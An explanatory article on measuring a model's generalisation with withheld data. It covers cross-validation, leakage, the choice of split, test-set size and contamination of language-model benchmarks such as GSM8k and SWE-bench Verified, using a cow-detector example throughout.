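# Testing whether a model generalises with withheld data and alternative measures

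## What generalisation means and what a withheld score measures

In statistics and machine learning, generalisation is a model's success on cases other than those its developers used to build it. A model here is a rule that turns an input into a prediction. Developers fit, or train, a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the rule, until its predictions match a set of examples with known answers. A close match on those examples is weak evidence that the model will predict others well, because its parameters were adjusted to produce that match. So developers usually withhold some examples, fit the model to the rest, and score it on the withheld ones.

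The resulting score estimates only how badly the model will err on further cases of the same kind, which is less than many of its users assume. It gives no information about cases of a different kind, or about whether the quantity scored is what the developers wanted.

Suppose a farmer has cameras around the farm and wants to know when a cow is in view. To build a detector, a developer collects 10,000 photographs from a few other farms. The cows in them stand in grassy fields, and the photographs without cows mostly show yards, lanes and buildings. Annotators label each photograph "cow" or "no cow", and the developer trains a neural network to reproduce the labels. The goal is to detect cows correctly wherever the farmer's cameras are. Agreement with the annotators' labels is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for that goal. The developer has to use some proxy because the network can only be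 trained on someone's record of whether a cow is present, which may differ from the truth.

### Why fresh examples give a fair score and training examples do not

Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for an input and $y$ for the right answer. The loss $L(y, f(x))$ is the penalty for predicting $f(x)$ when the answer was $y$. For the cow detector it can be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, which makes an average loss an error rate. The population error is the average loss over all the cases that some distribution $p(x,y)$ could produce:

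$$R(f) = E_{p(x,y)}[L(y, f(x))] = \int L(y, f(x))\, p(x,y)\, dx\, dy$$

Iain Murray and Arno Onken give this definition, under the name "generalization error", in the University of Edinburgh's *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* (2019), a set of course notes. Nobody can compute the integral, because nobody has $p$. (A developer who had it, they remark, would not need to learn anything from data.) What the developer can do is draw $M$ fresh cases from $p$ and average the loss over them:

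$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} L(y_m, f(x_m))$$

If the developer finishes the model before anyone draws the test cases, this average is an unbiased estimate of $R(f)$, meaning that its expected value is $R(f)$. The model $f$ is then a fixed function, so the loss on each test case has expected value $R(f)$ by definition, and so does the average of $M$ such losses. Any single test set may give an estimate that is too high or too low, but the estimates are not systematically off in either direction.

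That step requires the model to be fixed without regard to the test cases, but it doesn't require the cases to be independent of each other. Independence affects the precision of the average. With independent cases, the variance of the average shrinks in proportion to $1/M$, whereas fifty frames of one cow in one minute carry little more information than one frame.

Training error is the same average over the examples that the developer used for fitting. The argument's first premise fails here, because the fitting procedure picked $f$ for its low loss on those examples. For example, a cow detector could store all its training photographs with their labels, look up any photograph it receives, and answer "no cow" when it finds no match. Its training error would be zero, but if half of all new photographs contain a cow, its population error would be 50%.

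The bias has a definite direction whenever fitting really does minimise training error. Let $\hat{f}$ be the fitted model and $f^*$ the model of the same type with the lowest population error. Then

$$E[R_{train}(\hat{f})] \le E[R_{train}(f^*)] = R(f^*) \le E[R(\hat{f})]$$

The first inequality holds because $\hat{f}$ has the lowest training error on every data set. The equality holds because $f^*$ does not depend on the sample, so the training examples are equivalent to fresh examples for measuring its error. The last inequality holds because no model of the type has a lower population error than $f^*$. Training error therefore understates the error of $f^*$, which is itself no higher than the error of the model the developer has. Neural networks rarely reach the exact minimum of their training error, so the proof does not strictly cover them, but their training error is usually too low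 as well.

A very small model illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose it predicts the next measurement as the average of $n$ past ones, and measurements scatter around their true mean with variance $\sigma^2$. Its expected squared error is $\sigma^2(1 - 1/n)$ on the past measurements and $\sigma^2(1 + 1/n)$ on a new one. With ten measurements and a variance of 1, these errors are 0.9 and 1.1, while predicting the true mean would give an expected error of 1.0 on both. The gap grows with the number of parameters. For a correctly specified linear regression with $k$ coefficients, the factors become $1 - k/n$ and $1 + k/n$ (the second for new outcomes at the same inputs), so fitting five coefficients to ten measurements gives expected errors of 0.5 and 1.5.

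We cannot rank models of different complexity by their training error. In their University of Edinburgh notes, Murray and Onken compare linear regression with a constant function. A regression with its slopes set to zero is a constant function, so linear regression always fits the training data at least as well, even when the data are pure noise.

### Origins in test psychology and statistics

Psychologists met this bias when predicting success in school or at work from batteries of test scores. They fitted a regression equation to a sample of people and reported its multiple correlation, which is the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes in that sample. *The Parameters of Cross-Validation* (Herzberg, 1969) explains that this figure runs high because fitting adapts the equation to the peculiarities of the sample. In 1931 S. C. Larson studied what he called the shrinkage of the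 correlation by randomly dividing an educational sample, fitting an equation on one part and testing it on the other. Larson's rash conclusions prompted R. J. Wherry to derive a correction the same year. For $N$ people, $n$ predictors and a sample correlation $r$, the form now usually used estimates the squared population correlation as $1 - \frac{N-1}{N-n-1}(1 - r^2)$. With fifty people, ten tests and an $r^2$ of 0.40, the estimate is 0.25. This estimate applies to the best possible equation; a later formula by Lord and Nicholson, for the equation the psychologist actually fitted, gives 0.08. These corrections rest on assumptions that real data often violate, and many investigators preferred to apply the old weights to a second sample. This practice became known as cross-validation, and Herzberg cites C. I. Mosier's contribution to a 1951 symposium for the name.

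For Mosier's generation, "cross-validation" meant a single split, or two with the halves exchanged. Statisticians developed the modern method. Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, credits Mosteller and Tukey (1968) with the first clear general account of leaving out one case at a time, so that every case serves once as the test. Stone's own addition was to use the errors on the omitted cases to choose the predictor, and then to assess that choice with a second layer of omissions. Seymour Geisser, partly for philosophical reasons, independently arrived at the same method of choice and named it predictive sample reuse. Geisser (1975), in *Predictivism and Sample Reuse*, complained that statisticians spent their effort on parameters that no observation could contradict, whereas anyone who predicts observable things can be caught out by "a sly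 client withholding a random portion of the data". Stone was more guarded about what such a test could establish, and preferred the word "assessment" to "validation", which he thought had "a ring of excessive confidence about it".

### Overfitting and the three data sets

A model overfits when training improves its score through features that do not carry over to new cases. Murray and Onken illustrate this in the University of Edinburgh notes by fitting polynomials of increasing order to a few points. Training error fell steadily as the order rose. Error on withheld points fell at first, was lowest at the fifth order and later rose. The quadratic was not flexible enough to follow the data, and the ninth-order curve fit noise. Murray and Onken would probably have picked the fourth order, since the withheld errors from the fourth to the seventh were about the same and the fourth was the simplest.

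By comparing the curves on the withheld points, however, they had also used those points to make a decision. The winner of such a comparison is partly the best model and partly the luckiest, so its winning score tends to be better than its later performance. This is why the standard arrangement has three data sets:

- Training data, to which the developer fits the parameters. For the cow detector this might be 8,000 of the photographs.
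- Validation data, perhaps 1,000 photographs, on which the developer compares candidate models (larger and smaller networks, longer and shorter training).
- Test data, the last 1,000, on which the developer assesses the final choice.

Some authors swap the names of the last two. Whichever names are used, one set has to stay out of every decision, because the proof of unbiasedness requires the model to be a fixed function, and it is fixed only with respect to data that had no influence on it.

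Overfitting is hard to define exactly. Under the definition in Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook, a model overfits if some alternative has higher training error but lower population error. Murray and Onken object that almost every model ever fitted meets this condition. The gap between training and validation error is not a good substitute, although some practitioners reject models because the gap is large. Suppose one cow detector has 0% error in training and 6% on the validation photographs, and another has 7% and 8%. The first is the better choice despite its much larger gap, because the farmer will use it on new photographs. The gap is useful as a hint about what to try next, such as a simpler model or more data.

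### Three gaps between a training score and the goal

A model that does well in training still has three gaps to cross before it does what its developers want. Let $p$ be the distribution behind the developer's photographs and $q$ the distribution of what the farmer's cameras will see. Let $R_p$ and $R_q$ be the error rates under each, counted against the kind of labels that the annotators give, and let $G_q$ be the error rate in use counted against the truth. Then

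$$G_q = R_{train} + (R_p - R_{train}) + (R_q - R_p) + (G_q - R_q)$$

This is only arithmetic, but it shows that a small value in one bracket doesn't limit the others. In an invented example, the detector has an error of 1% in training, 4% on new photographs from the same farms, 20% on photographs from the farmer's cameras when judged by the annotators' standards, and 30% on those same photographs when judged by whether a cow was actually present. The brackets are then 3, 16 and 10 percentage points.

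The first bracket is the gap between error on the training examples and error on new examples of the same kind. This gap is large if the cow detector has learnt details of particular photographs, such as a certain fence post or the ear tag of an animal that appears in two hundred pictures. The right check is to withhold photographs at random. The detector's average error on them estimates $R_p$, and subtracting the training error gives an estimate of the gap. Near-copies make this estimate unreliable, because if frames of the tagged animal fall on both sides of the split, the detector can recognise the tag in the test as well.

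The second gap lies between the training distribution and the cases met in use. In the developer's collection, grass is an excellent sign of a cow, so a network that responds to grass will score well. It will score just as well on photographs withheld at random from that collection, because the cows in those are standing on grass too, but it will miss cows in a barn or in snow. Withholding more photographs from the same collection only measures $R_p$ more precisely. The developer needs data drawn differently, such as photographs from other farms and seasons, of cows on concrete, and of fields with no cows in them. A score on such data combines the first two gaps, so it helps to compare it with the score on randomly withheld photographs. An error of 20% in the snow suggests that the change of setting is responsible only if the error on ordinary withheld photographs is low.

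Murray and Onken, in their University of Edinburgh notes, call the assumption that test items come from the distribution of interest "a big assumption, that's usually wrong", because most systems drift over time. They also warn that low test error does not show that a model has captured how the system works. Their example is a 2015 study of pneumonia patients, in which models suggested that asthma lowers a patient's risk, a pattern that came from selection effects in the data. A model can predict well using such a pattern as long as the selection stays the same, but a hospital that changed its care because of the predictions would change the selection.

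The third gap is between the proxy and the goal. Suppose that the annotators worked fast and overlooked cows lying down, so that photographs in which the only cow is lying down are labelled "no cow". A network that learns to ignore these cows agrees with the labels perfectly. Random withheld photographs contain the same mistake, and so do photographs from barns and snowfields if the same annotators label them in the same way. No new sample of photographs will expose the failure while the labelling stays the same. This matters because a cow that stays down may be ill, and is perhaps the one the farmer most wants to hear about. To detect the failure, the developer needs another measure of the goal, such as position data from location collars on the cows. Collars have faults too, such as flat batteries, but these have little to do with how easy a cow is to see in a photograph.

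The measure used to choose a model can also differ from the one used to judge it for less alarming reasons. Stone saw no very good reason why the two should be the same, though he held that the judging measure should stay fixed. In a simulation, he estimated the centre of samples of seven numbers and chose the estimator by cross-validation under various losses. For normally distributed numbers, judged by squared error, choosing by squared error reached 90% of the efficiency of the best standard estimator, while choosing by the square root of the absolute error reached 98%. For uniformly distributed numbers, squared error was the better guide, so neither loss is always the better guide. The result does mean that a developer can go on training the cow detector on the annotators' labels, which are cheap and plentiful, and still judge it by the collars.

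## Choosing what to withhold and keeping it out of training

A test score estimates the error rate on cases like the test cases, so the choice of test cases determines which error rate is estimated. The developer of the cow detector could withhold 1,000 photographs at random. They could also withhold every photograph of certain animals, every photograph taken after a certain date, or every photograph from one of the farms. The scores could differ widely, and each would support a different claim.

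### Kinds of split and the claim each supports

| Split | What the developer withholds | What the score estimates for the cow detector |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Photographs picked by lot | Error on more photographs of the same animals, from the same farms and period |
| Stratified by class | Photographs picked by lot from "cow" and "no cow" separately | The same error, with less luck in the draw |
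| Grouped | Every photograph of certain animals | Error on unfamiliar animals at familiar farms |
| By time, with a gap | Every photograph after a certain date, while discarding those from just before it | Error on later photographs from the same cameras |
| By site or domain | Every photograph from certain farms | Error on unfamiliar farms |

The developer should withhold the unit that will be new when the model is used. The farmer's cameras stand on a farm that contributed no photographs, so the developer should withhold whole farms. A program that will mark essays by new pupils should be tested on pupils whose essays were all kept out of training. If two things will be new at once, such as the farm and the year, the developer can train on early photographs from some farms and test on late photographs from the others.

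A random split is right when the model will be used only on further draws from the same source. Stratifying the split makes the score more precise, but the score still measures performance only on that source. Suppose only 100 of the 10,000 photographs contained a cow. A random tenth would include ten of them on average but could easily include seven or thirteen, and the estimate of how often the detector misses cows would be based on those few photographs. Drawing a tenth of each class separately fixes the number at ten. It also reproduces the collection's proportions, which may differ from those the farmer's cameras will see.

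Grouping keeps near-copies, like the frames of the tagged animal, on the same side of the split. If a camera takes five frames of every passing cow and the developer withholds a tenth of the frames at random instead of by group, about 9,999 in 10,000 withheld frames will have a near-copy in the training data. Medical data have the same problem. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, cite a study whose researchers claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images, although images of the same patients appeared in both the training and test data. They count this as leakage, meaning that information about the test cases reaches the model or its developers before the test.

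A split by date puts all the training data before all the test data, because a forecaster can't learn from the future. The developer should also discard some data at the boundary. Conditions on the last training day and the first test day are nearly identical, which makes the first test days too easy to predict, and the labels may overlap as well. Suppose a model predicts whether a cow will fall ill within thirty days, and the test period starts on 1 July. The label for a training example from 20 June depends on events up to 20 July, many of which fall in the test period. Discarding the last thirty days of training data removes the overlap, but the model then can't learn from the most recent month.

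Splitting the data by site can expose differences that nobody thought to record. Kapoor and Narayanan mention models that detected pneumonia in images from one hospital but failed on images from another, because the hospitals produced their images in subtly different ways. They also warn against leaving hard cases out of the test set. Researchers studying autism prediction excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, so the score did not apply to the people a clinic would see.

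### Random splits in ecological data

Splits by group or place usually give worse scores than random splits, and a developer may suspect that they are too harsh. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017) noted in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* that ecologists had shown many times that withholding whole blocks of data raises the estimated error, but few had shown that the higher estimate is closer to the true error.

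To check this, Roberts and colleagues simulated data so that they could know the true error. They created 100 artificial landscapes, each a grid of 50 by 50 cells, in which the abundance of a species depended on four environmental variables. Neighbouring cells had similar environments, as they do in nature. For each landscape they fitted a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) and measured its true error by applying it to the other 99 landscapes. They then compared the true error with the errors a researcher with a single landscape would have estimated.

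Testing on the training cells gave much too low an error, and so did withholding cells at random. A randomly withheld cell usually had neighbours in the training data, and a model can predict a cell quite well from its neighbours without having learnt how the species responds to its environment. Withholding square blocks of cells gave estimates much closer to the true error, as did withholding one cell at a time and leaving a circle of cells around it out of training. The blocks had to be considerably larger than the distance over which the model's errors were correlated (about ten cells), because cells at the edge of a block still have close neighbours outside it. For the circles, a radius equal to that distance was enough.

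The same team found a similar pattern in satellite tracks of 43 female elk in Alberta, Canada. They modelled which places the elk preferred by comparing recorded positions with random points in the animals' home ranges. They tested the model by five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests the model on each part after fitting it to the other four. When each elk's positions were split equally among the five parts, the model's performance seemed outstanding. When all of an elk's positions went into the same part, average performance was notably lower and varied far more from part to part. The model already included a separate baseline for each elk, a standard correction for repeated measurements, but this had not prevented the first test from overestimating performance. When Roberts and colleagues also kept elk with overlapping home ranges in the same part, performance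 fell no further, which suggests that the individual animal was the right unit to withhold.

The score does not always level off like this. Roberts and colleagues also used climate records to model where Douglas-fir grows in western North America. The model's errors were uncorrelated beyond about 220 km, but its accuracy kept falling as they moved the training sites much further than that from the test sites. They thought the most likely reason was that competitors, diseases and local adaptation change across a continent. A model can fit some of this geographic variation through its climate variables, which makes its errors look independent even though the places are not. They therefore treat the distance over which errors are correlated as the minimum separation between training and test sites, and advise measuring correlation in the raw data too.

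Blocks can also be too large. If a block contains every example of some climate, withholding it means testing the model on conditions absent from its training data. Roberts and colleagues accept that this makes the score too pessimistic if the model will only be used in familiar conditions. For example, if only one of the developer's farms ever has snow, withholding that farm is a fair test for farmers whose climate is missing from the training data, but not for those whose weather resembles that of the remaining farms. When the model will only be used in familiar conditions, Roberts and colleagues recommend making blocks no larger than necessary and keeping a similar range of conditions in the training and withheld data.

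The wrong split can also lead a developer to choose the wrong model. In another of their simulations, 50 invented species had body masses that depended on latitude through a curve with three parameters, and related species deviated from the curve in similar ways. Cross-validation that ignored this relatedness selected the right number of parameters in at most 18% of runs, and more often selected an overly complex curve. Withholding groups of related species worked better, but dividing the species into five such groups overestimated the error, so even a sensible blocked split only approximates it.

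### Leakage before the split

Choosing the right unit is not enough to keep test information out of training. Before fitting a model, most projects fill in missing values, rescale measurements and discard variables that look useless. If the developer does this to the whole collection before splitting it, the test cases influence the model.

A simulation with pure noise shows how large the effect can be. There are 50 samples, 25 in each of two classes, and each sample has 5,000 random measurements unrelated to its class, so every classifier has a true error rate of 50%. An analyst uses all 50 samples to find the 100 measurements most strongly correlated with the class, then builds and cross-validates a classifier using only those 100. The classifier assigns each new sample to the class of the most similar known sample. Over 50 runs, the average cross-validated error was 3%.

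The fault is in the screening. With 50 samples, the correlation between a noise measurement and the class has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so about a hundred of the 5,000 measurements will have a correlation above 0.29 by luck. The screening selects these lucky ones, and they were lucky partly because of the samples that the analyst later withholds. In one random set of ten withheld samples, the selected measurements still had an average correlation of 0.28 with the class, although the true value is zero. The correct order is:

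1. Divide the samples into parts at random.
2. For each part, choose the 100 measurements using only the samples in the other parts.
3. Fit the classifier to those same samples.
4. Predict the classes in the part left out and count the errors.
5. Average the error over all the parts.

In this order, the selected measurements have an average correlation of about zero with the class in the part left out, and the estimated error returns to about 50%. The analyst has to repeat the screening for every part, which adds only computing time.

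In a second simulation, having many measurements did not by itself make the cross-validation error systematically too low, even though one measurement may happen to separate the classes in the whole data set and therefore in every part. The simulation used 20 samples, 500 noise measurements and a classifier that applies a single cut-off to a single measurement. When the analyst chose the measurement and the cut-off afresh for each part, the error averaged about 50%, though individual runs varied a good deal.

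Statisticians usually make an exception for steps that ignore the outcomes. For example, an analyst may keep the 1,000 measurements with the highest variance over all the samples and then split the data, because calculating variance doesn't use the outcomes. Kapoor and Narayanan are stricter, and count any processing of training and test data together as leakage. Their rule is easier to follow, since it is not always obvious whether a step uses the outcomes. A program that fills in missing values, for instance, may use every column in the table, including the outcomes. Oversampling, which copies or imitates examples of a rare class to make it more common, also causes leakage if it comes before the split, because versions of the same example end up in both the training and test data.

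A feature can also reveal the answer even when the split is clean. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study that predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient was taking drugs for it. For the cow detector, the equivalent would be a file name that records which folder the annotator put the photograph in. No rule about splitting can catch this, so someone who knows the field has to check whether each feature will be available, and still informative, when the model makes predictions.

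### How common leakage is in published science

Kapoor and Narayanan looked for reviews in which researchers had reported such errors in their own fields. Their 2022 preprint listed 20 reviews from 17 fields, covering 329 affected papers. The journal version, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023), also covers 17 fields but lists 294 affected papers. By May 2024, their running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* web page had grown to 41 reviews from 30 fields, covering 648 papers.

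These totals depend on what counts as an affected paper. For one review in radiology, the preprint counted all 62 papers as affected, and the later list counts 16. One review in law contributes 156 of the 648. The list also does not give a rate for science as a whole, because people tend to review a field for errors when they suspect some. In the twenty reviews that give the number of papers examined, 560 of 1,014 papers (55%) had pitfalls, or 48% without the law review. But most reviewers read the papers and not the code, so they will have missed errors. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore call their survey a lower bound.

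To see how much leakage can matter, Kapoor and Narayanan re-analysed studies of civil war prediction. Several papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex models such as random forests far outperformed logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. They found leakage in all four papers that made this comparison. One paper filled in missing values for the training and test data together, two reused the resulting data set, and the fourth used variables that were proxies for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression. A reader could not have found any of these errors from the papers alone.

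Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in a "model info sheet", arguing that each type of leakage is absent. They concede that this cannot stop anyone from making false claims, and that outsiders can verify a sheet only if they can rerun the analysis. A developer with a product can check for leakage more directly by trying the product on a small scale first. Running the cow detector on one new farm for a month would expose most kinds of leakage, because the farm's photographs did not exist when the developer was processing the data.

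### Contamination of language-model tests

The people who develop a large language model usually don't write the tests used to evaluate it, and neither group fully controls the split between training and test data. Developers train these models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web. The standard tests, called benchmarks, are often on the web too, along with copies, translations and discussions of their questions. Contamination is leakage in which test items or their answers appear in the training corpus. It can also happen in later rounds of training, for instance if someone assembles practice problems that closely follow a benchmark.

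Developers commonly try to keep test items out of training by deleting any text that shares long runs of words with a benchmark. Some also delete text that is close in meaning according to a numerical measure of similarity. Exact matching misses paraphrases, while a looser filter removes legitimate text. Outsiders usually can't inspect the corpus to check how well the filtering worked.

Outsiders can, however, write new questions and see whether scores drop. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* for GSM8k, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI had published in 2021. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems in the same style, without help from any language model, and called the new set GSM1k. A model that has learnt school arithmetic should do about equally well on both sets.

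This comparison works only if the new problems are no harder than the old ones, and Zhang and colleagues put much of their effort into meeting that condition. They matched the two sets on the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. They also showed people four old problems and a new one and paid them to find the new one. People picked correctly 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Finally, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in fifteen minutes. They averaged 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones, which suggests that the new set was, if anything, slightly easier. With so few people, that difference could be due to chance, so this check alone could not rule out a small difference in either direction.

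Accuracy on the new problems was up to 8 percentage points lower. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, while the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, showed little or no drop. This pattern is better evidence than any single drop. With about 1,200 problems in each set, the difference between two scores near 70% has a standard error of almost 2 points, but chance alone would not lower the scores of nearly every model in a family. If the new problems had been much harder, more models should have done worse on them.

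Zhang and colleagues then measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8k test problems. Models that assigned a higher probability tended to have larger drops, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. This suggests that memorisation is part of the explanation, but most of the variation remains unexplained. Memorisation had not replaced ability, since a small model called Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model with over 25 times as many parameters.

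A missing drop does not show that a model never saw the test. Suppose that a model solves a fraction $a$ of new problems, and that it has also memorised the answers to a fraction $m$ of the old ones, regardless of their difficulty. Its accuracy on the old set is then $a + m(1-a)$, so the drop is

$$m(1-a)$$

If the model has memorised half the old problems, the drop is 25 points when $a$ is 50% and only 2.5 points when $a$ is 95%. Strong models gain little from memorising problems they could solve anyway. Zhang and colleagues leaned towards a similar explanation for the leading models' results. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, and they thought it unlikely that the company had kept the test out of the training data for that model alone.

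SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from public software projects. In each task, a model must fix a reported fault, and its solution is checked with the project's tests. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of the set, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, so the small drops of 2024 did not show that the best models were free of contamination. It also examined the 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole set, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

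The two faults may well reinforce each other. A test that rejects good alternatives still accepts the project's original repair, so a model that remembers that repair can pass where a more capable model that doesn't remember it fails. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

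### Rewritten, fresh, dated and private test items

The remedy that takes the least work is to rewrite existing items. Some researchers turn a benchmark problem into a template, and a program fills in new numbers for every test, so no model is tested on the same problem twice. Zhang and colleagues report that one such project found signs of substantial contamination on MATH, a harder benchmark, even in frontier models. Templates therefore expose memorised answers, but they cover only a tiny part of the possible problems, and a model that has memorised the method for one template will pass every version of it.

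Newly written items cover a wider range but cost much more. Zhang and colleagues started with 2,108 problems. A second group of people solved each one without seeing the intended answer, and 1,419 passed this check. After a general audit and a step to match answer sizes, 1,205 remained, so the team discarded more than two in five of the problems it had paid for. Most adults can write and check these school arithmetic problems, but items that challenge the models of 2026 require experts. Once the new items are public, they are open to the same contamination as the ones they replaced.

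Test items don't need to be secret if the evaluator records when each one first appeared and tests a model only on problems newer than its training data. Contests and software projects regularly supply new problems, so the evaluator can collect them without much effort. But an item stays new only until developers train the next model, and the evaluator has to trust the developer's account of when the training data end. Difficulty can also change between batches, so a lower score on recent problems may mean that they are harder. Evaluators can check for this by comparing how people or older models do on both batches. Zhang and colleagues did so for GSM8k and GSM1k, using two models trained only on data from before 2021. The models' scores on the two sets were almost the same, but both models were so weak that a moderate difference in difficulty might not have shown.

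A private test set lasts longer than a public one if it stays secret. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k unpublished, but to test commercial models they had to send the questions to the companies' servers. They believed that companies do not usually train on such queries, but could not verify this. As a precaution, they held back a few finished problems that were not part of GSM1k. If a model later does better on GSM1k than on these problems, the GSM1k questions have probably leaked. However, a small reserve can reveal only a large leak, because a score near 70% on 100 problems has a standard error of almost 5 percentage points. Repeated testing can make even a secret set less useful, because developers learn something from every score.

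Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Faulty tests like those in SWE-bench Verified would be much harder to discover in a set that only its owner could read. Zhang and colleagues limited this problem by promising to publish GSM1k in June 2025, or earlier if three independently developed open models reached 95% on it.

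## Deciding how much data to withhold

Each photograph the developer withholds makes the test score more precise but leaves one fewer for training. The gain in precision depends on how many photographs the test set already has, and the harm to the model depends on how much it would still have learnt from more data. A developer who always withholds the same percentage takes neither into account. In their University of Edinburgh notes, Murray and Onken see no real justification for the common split into 80% training, 10% validation and 10% test data, though they doubt anyone would question it.

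### The precision of a test score

If a model's true accuracy is $p$ and the $n$ test items are independent, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and falls within about two standard errors of $p$ in 95% of draws. At 90% accuracy, 100 items give a margin of about 6 percentage points either way, 1,000 items about 2 points and 10,000 items about 0.6. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

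The formula does not include the size of the collection the test items came from. For this reason Konstantin (2011), a blogger, calls splits such as 75/25 arbitrary and advises choosing the number of test items instead. If a score uses only some of the test items, $n$ counts only those. In his example, a model labels 400 of 10,000 test items positive. Its accuracy over all 10,000 has a margin of under 1 point, but the share of its positive labels that are correct has a margin of about 5 points, because $n$ is 400. Similarly, if 50 of the cow detector's 1,000 test photographs show a cow lying down, the developer has only those 50 to measure how often it misses such cows.

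Measuring a low error rate takes a larger test set. A detector that makes no mistakes on 100 photographs has an estimated standard error of zero, yet a detector with a true error rate of 3% would get a perfect score about one time in twenty. 37steps' *error in error* recommends, as a rule of thumb, trusting the usual two-standard-error margin only if the number of items times the error rate is at least 10. In *What size test set gives good error rate estimates?*, Guyon, Makhoul and colleagues (1998) arrived at a test set of at least 10,000 independent characters for handwriting recognisers with an error rate of around 1%. A recogniser with that error rate would make about 100 errors on such a test, giving a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, a tenth of the error rate.

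A developer who has no idea of the accuracy in advance can use Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any $p$ and any $n$. The probability that the measured accuracy is off by $e$ or more is at most $2\exp(-2ne^2)$. Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability $d$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/d)}{2e^2}$$

For a margin of 2 points with 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 4,600 items. The standard-error formula gives about 860 at 90% accuracy and 2,400 at 50%, its worst case. Hoeffding's number is higher because the inequality provides a guarantee, while the standard-error formula is an approximation. Most developers know enough about their model's accuracy to use fewer items than Hoeffding's number.

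### An example with 1,000 photographs

To see the other side of the trade-off, the developer needs a learning curve, which relates a model's error to the number of training examples. Suppose there are only 1,000 photographs, and a detector trained on $m$ of them has an error rate of $0.05 + 1/\sqrt{m}$. Training on all 1,000 would give an error rate of 8.2%, but leave no photographs for measuring it.

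| Withheld | Error of the resulting detector | Increase over training on all 1,000 | Standard error of the test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.3% | 0.2 points | 2.8 points |
| 20% | 8.5% | 0.4 points | 2.0 points |
| 30% | 8.8% | 0.6 points | 1.6 points |
| 50% | 9.5% | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |
| 80% | 12.1% | 3.9 points | 1.2 points |

Withholding 80% is a bad choice, since it raises the error by 2.6 points compared with withholding half and hardly improves the precision. The choice among the other rows depends on what the score is for. If the farmer will install the detector anyway, the developer should withhold little. If the farmer instead wants evidence that the error is below 10%, withholding 10% puts the error 1.7 points below that limit, but with a standard error of 2.8. Withholding half reduces the standard error to 1.3, but the error is then only 0.5 points below the limit.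 Withholding 20% or 30% does best, but the error is still only about three quarters of a standard error below the limit, so no split of these 1,000 photographs is likely to satisfy the farmer.

With 10,000 photographs and the same curve, withholding 10% raises the error by 0.05 points and gives a standard error of 0.75 points, so the choice of how much to withhold matters much less.

The curve in this example is invented, but its shape is common. *Learning Curves*, a paper on predicting the errors of classifiers, models test error as a power law that falls towards a fixed value. Viering and Loog's *The Shape of Learning Curves* reviews evidence that curves often follow a power law or an exponential, along with more complicated cases. A developer can roughly estimate the local slope by training on half of the training data and then on three quarters. If the error hardly changes, withholding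 more data has little effect on the model's performance.

### Theory about the best fraction

Most theoretical work on the split concerns validation data, which the developer uses to choose a model. Too few validation examples then lead to a bad choice, and not just to an imprecise score. Kearns (1997), in *A Bound on the Error of Cross Validation*, derived a limit on the error of the chosen model and asked which fraction minimises it. In his main example, the right answer alternates between yes and no along a line divided into $s$ equal segments, and the developer has to choose how many segments the model should have. With $m$ examples and a fraction $\gamma$ withheld, the error is roughly

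$$\sqrt{\frac{s}{(1-\gamma)m}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log m}{\gamma m}}$$

The first term is the error from fitting the model to limited data, and the second is the error from choosing between models on limited data. The sum is lowest when $\gamma/(1-\gamma) = (\log m / s)^{1/3}$. The best fraction to withhold is therefore smaller for more complex problems. For 10,000 examples (and logarithms to base 2), it is 52% with 10 segments, 34% with 100 and 19% with 1,000.

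Kearns warned against taking these numbers literally, because the derivation treats a limit on the error as the error itself. He also ran the problem on 5,000 examples with 30% of the labels corrupted. Withholding anywhere from 10% to 50% of the data worked almost equally well with 10 segments, but withholding half was clearly worse with 100. Withholding about 10% was close to the best for 10, 100 and 500 segments, which gives some support to the conventional choice, at least on this artificial problem.

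A developer could avoid withholding validation data by choosing the model with the lowest training error after adding a penalty for complexity. But Kearns, Mansour and colleagues showed that there are two types of problem where any such method must do badly on at least one of them, while choosing the model by its error on withheld data does well on both.

The best fraction can be much smaller if the developer has less to decide. In *Asymptotic Statistical Theory of Overtraining and Cross-Validation*, Amari, Murata and colleagues (1997) studied data withheld only to decide when to stop training a neural network. For a network with $k$ parameters and plenty of examples, they derived a best fraction of about $1/\sqrt{2k}$, or 7% for 100 parameters. They report that Isabelle Guyon had found similar scaling by another route, with the fraction shrinking as the square root of the VC dimension (a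 measure of how flexible a type of model is) grows. When there were more than about thirty examples per parameter, withholding any data made the network worse, because the benefit of stopping early was smaller than the harm from training on fewer examples. With fewer examples per parameter, withholding data helped a great deal. The formula does not cover networks with more parameters than training examples.

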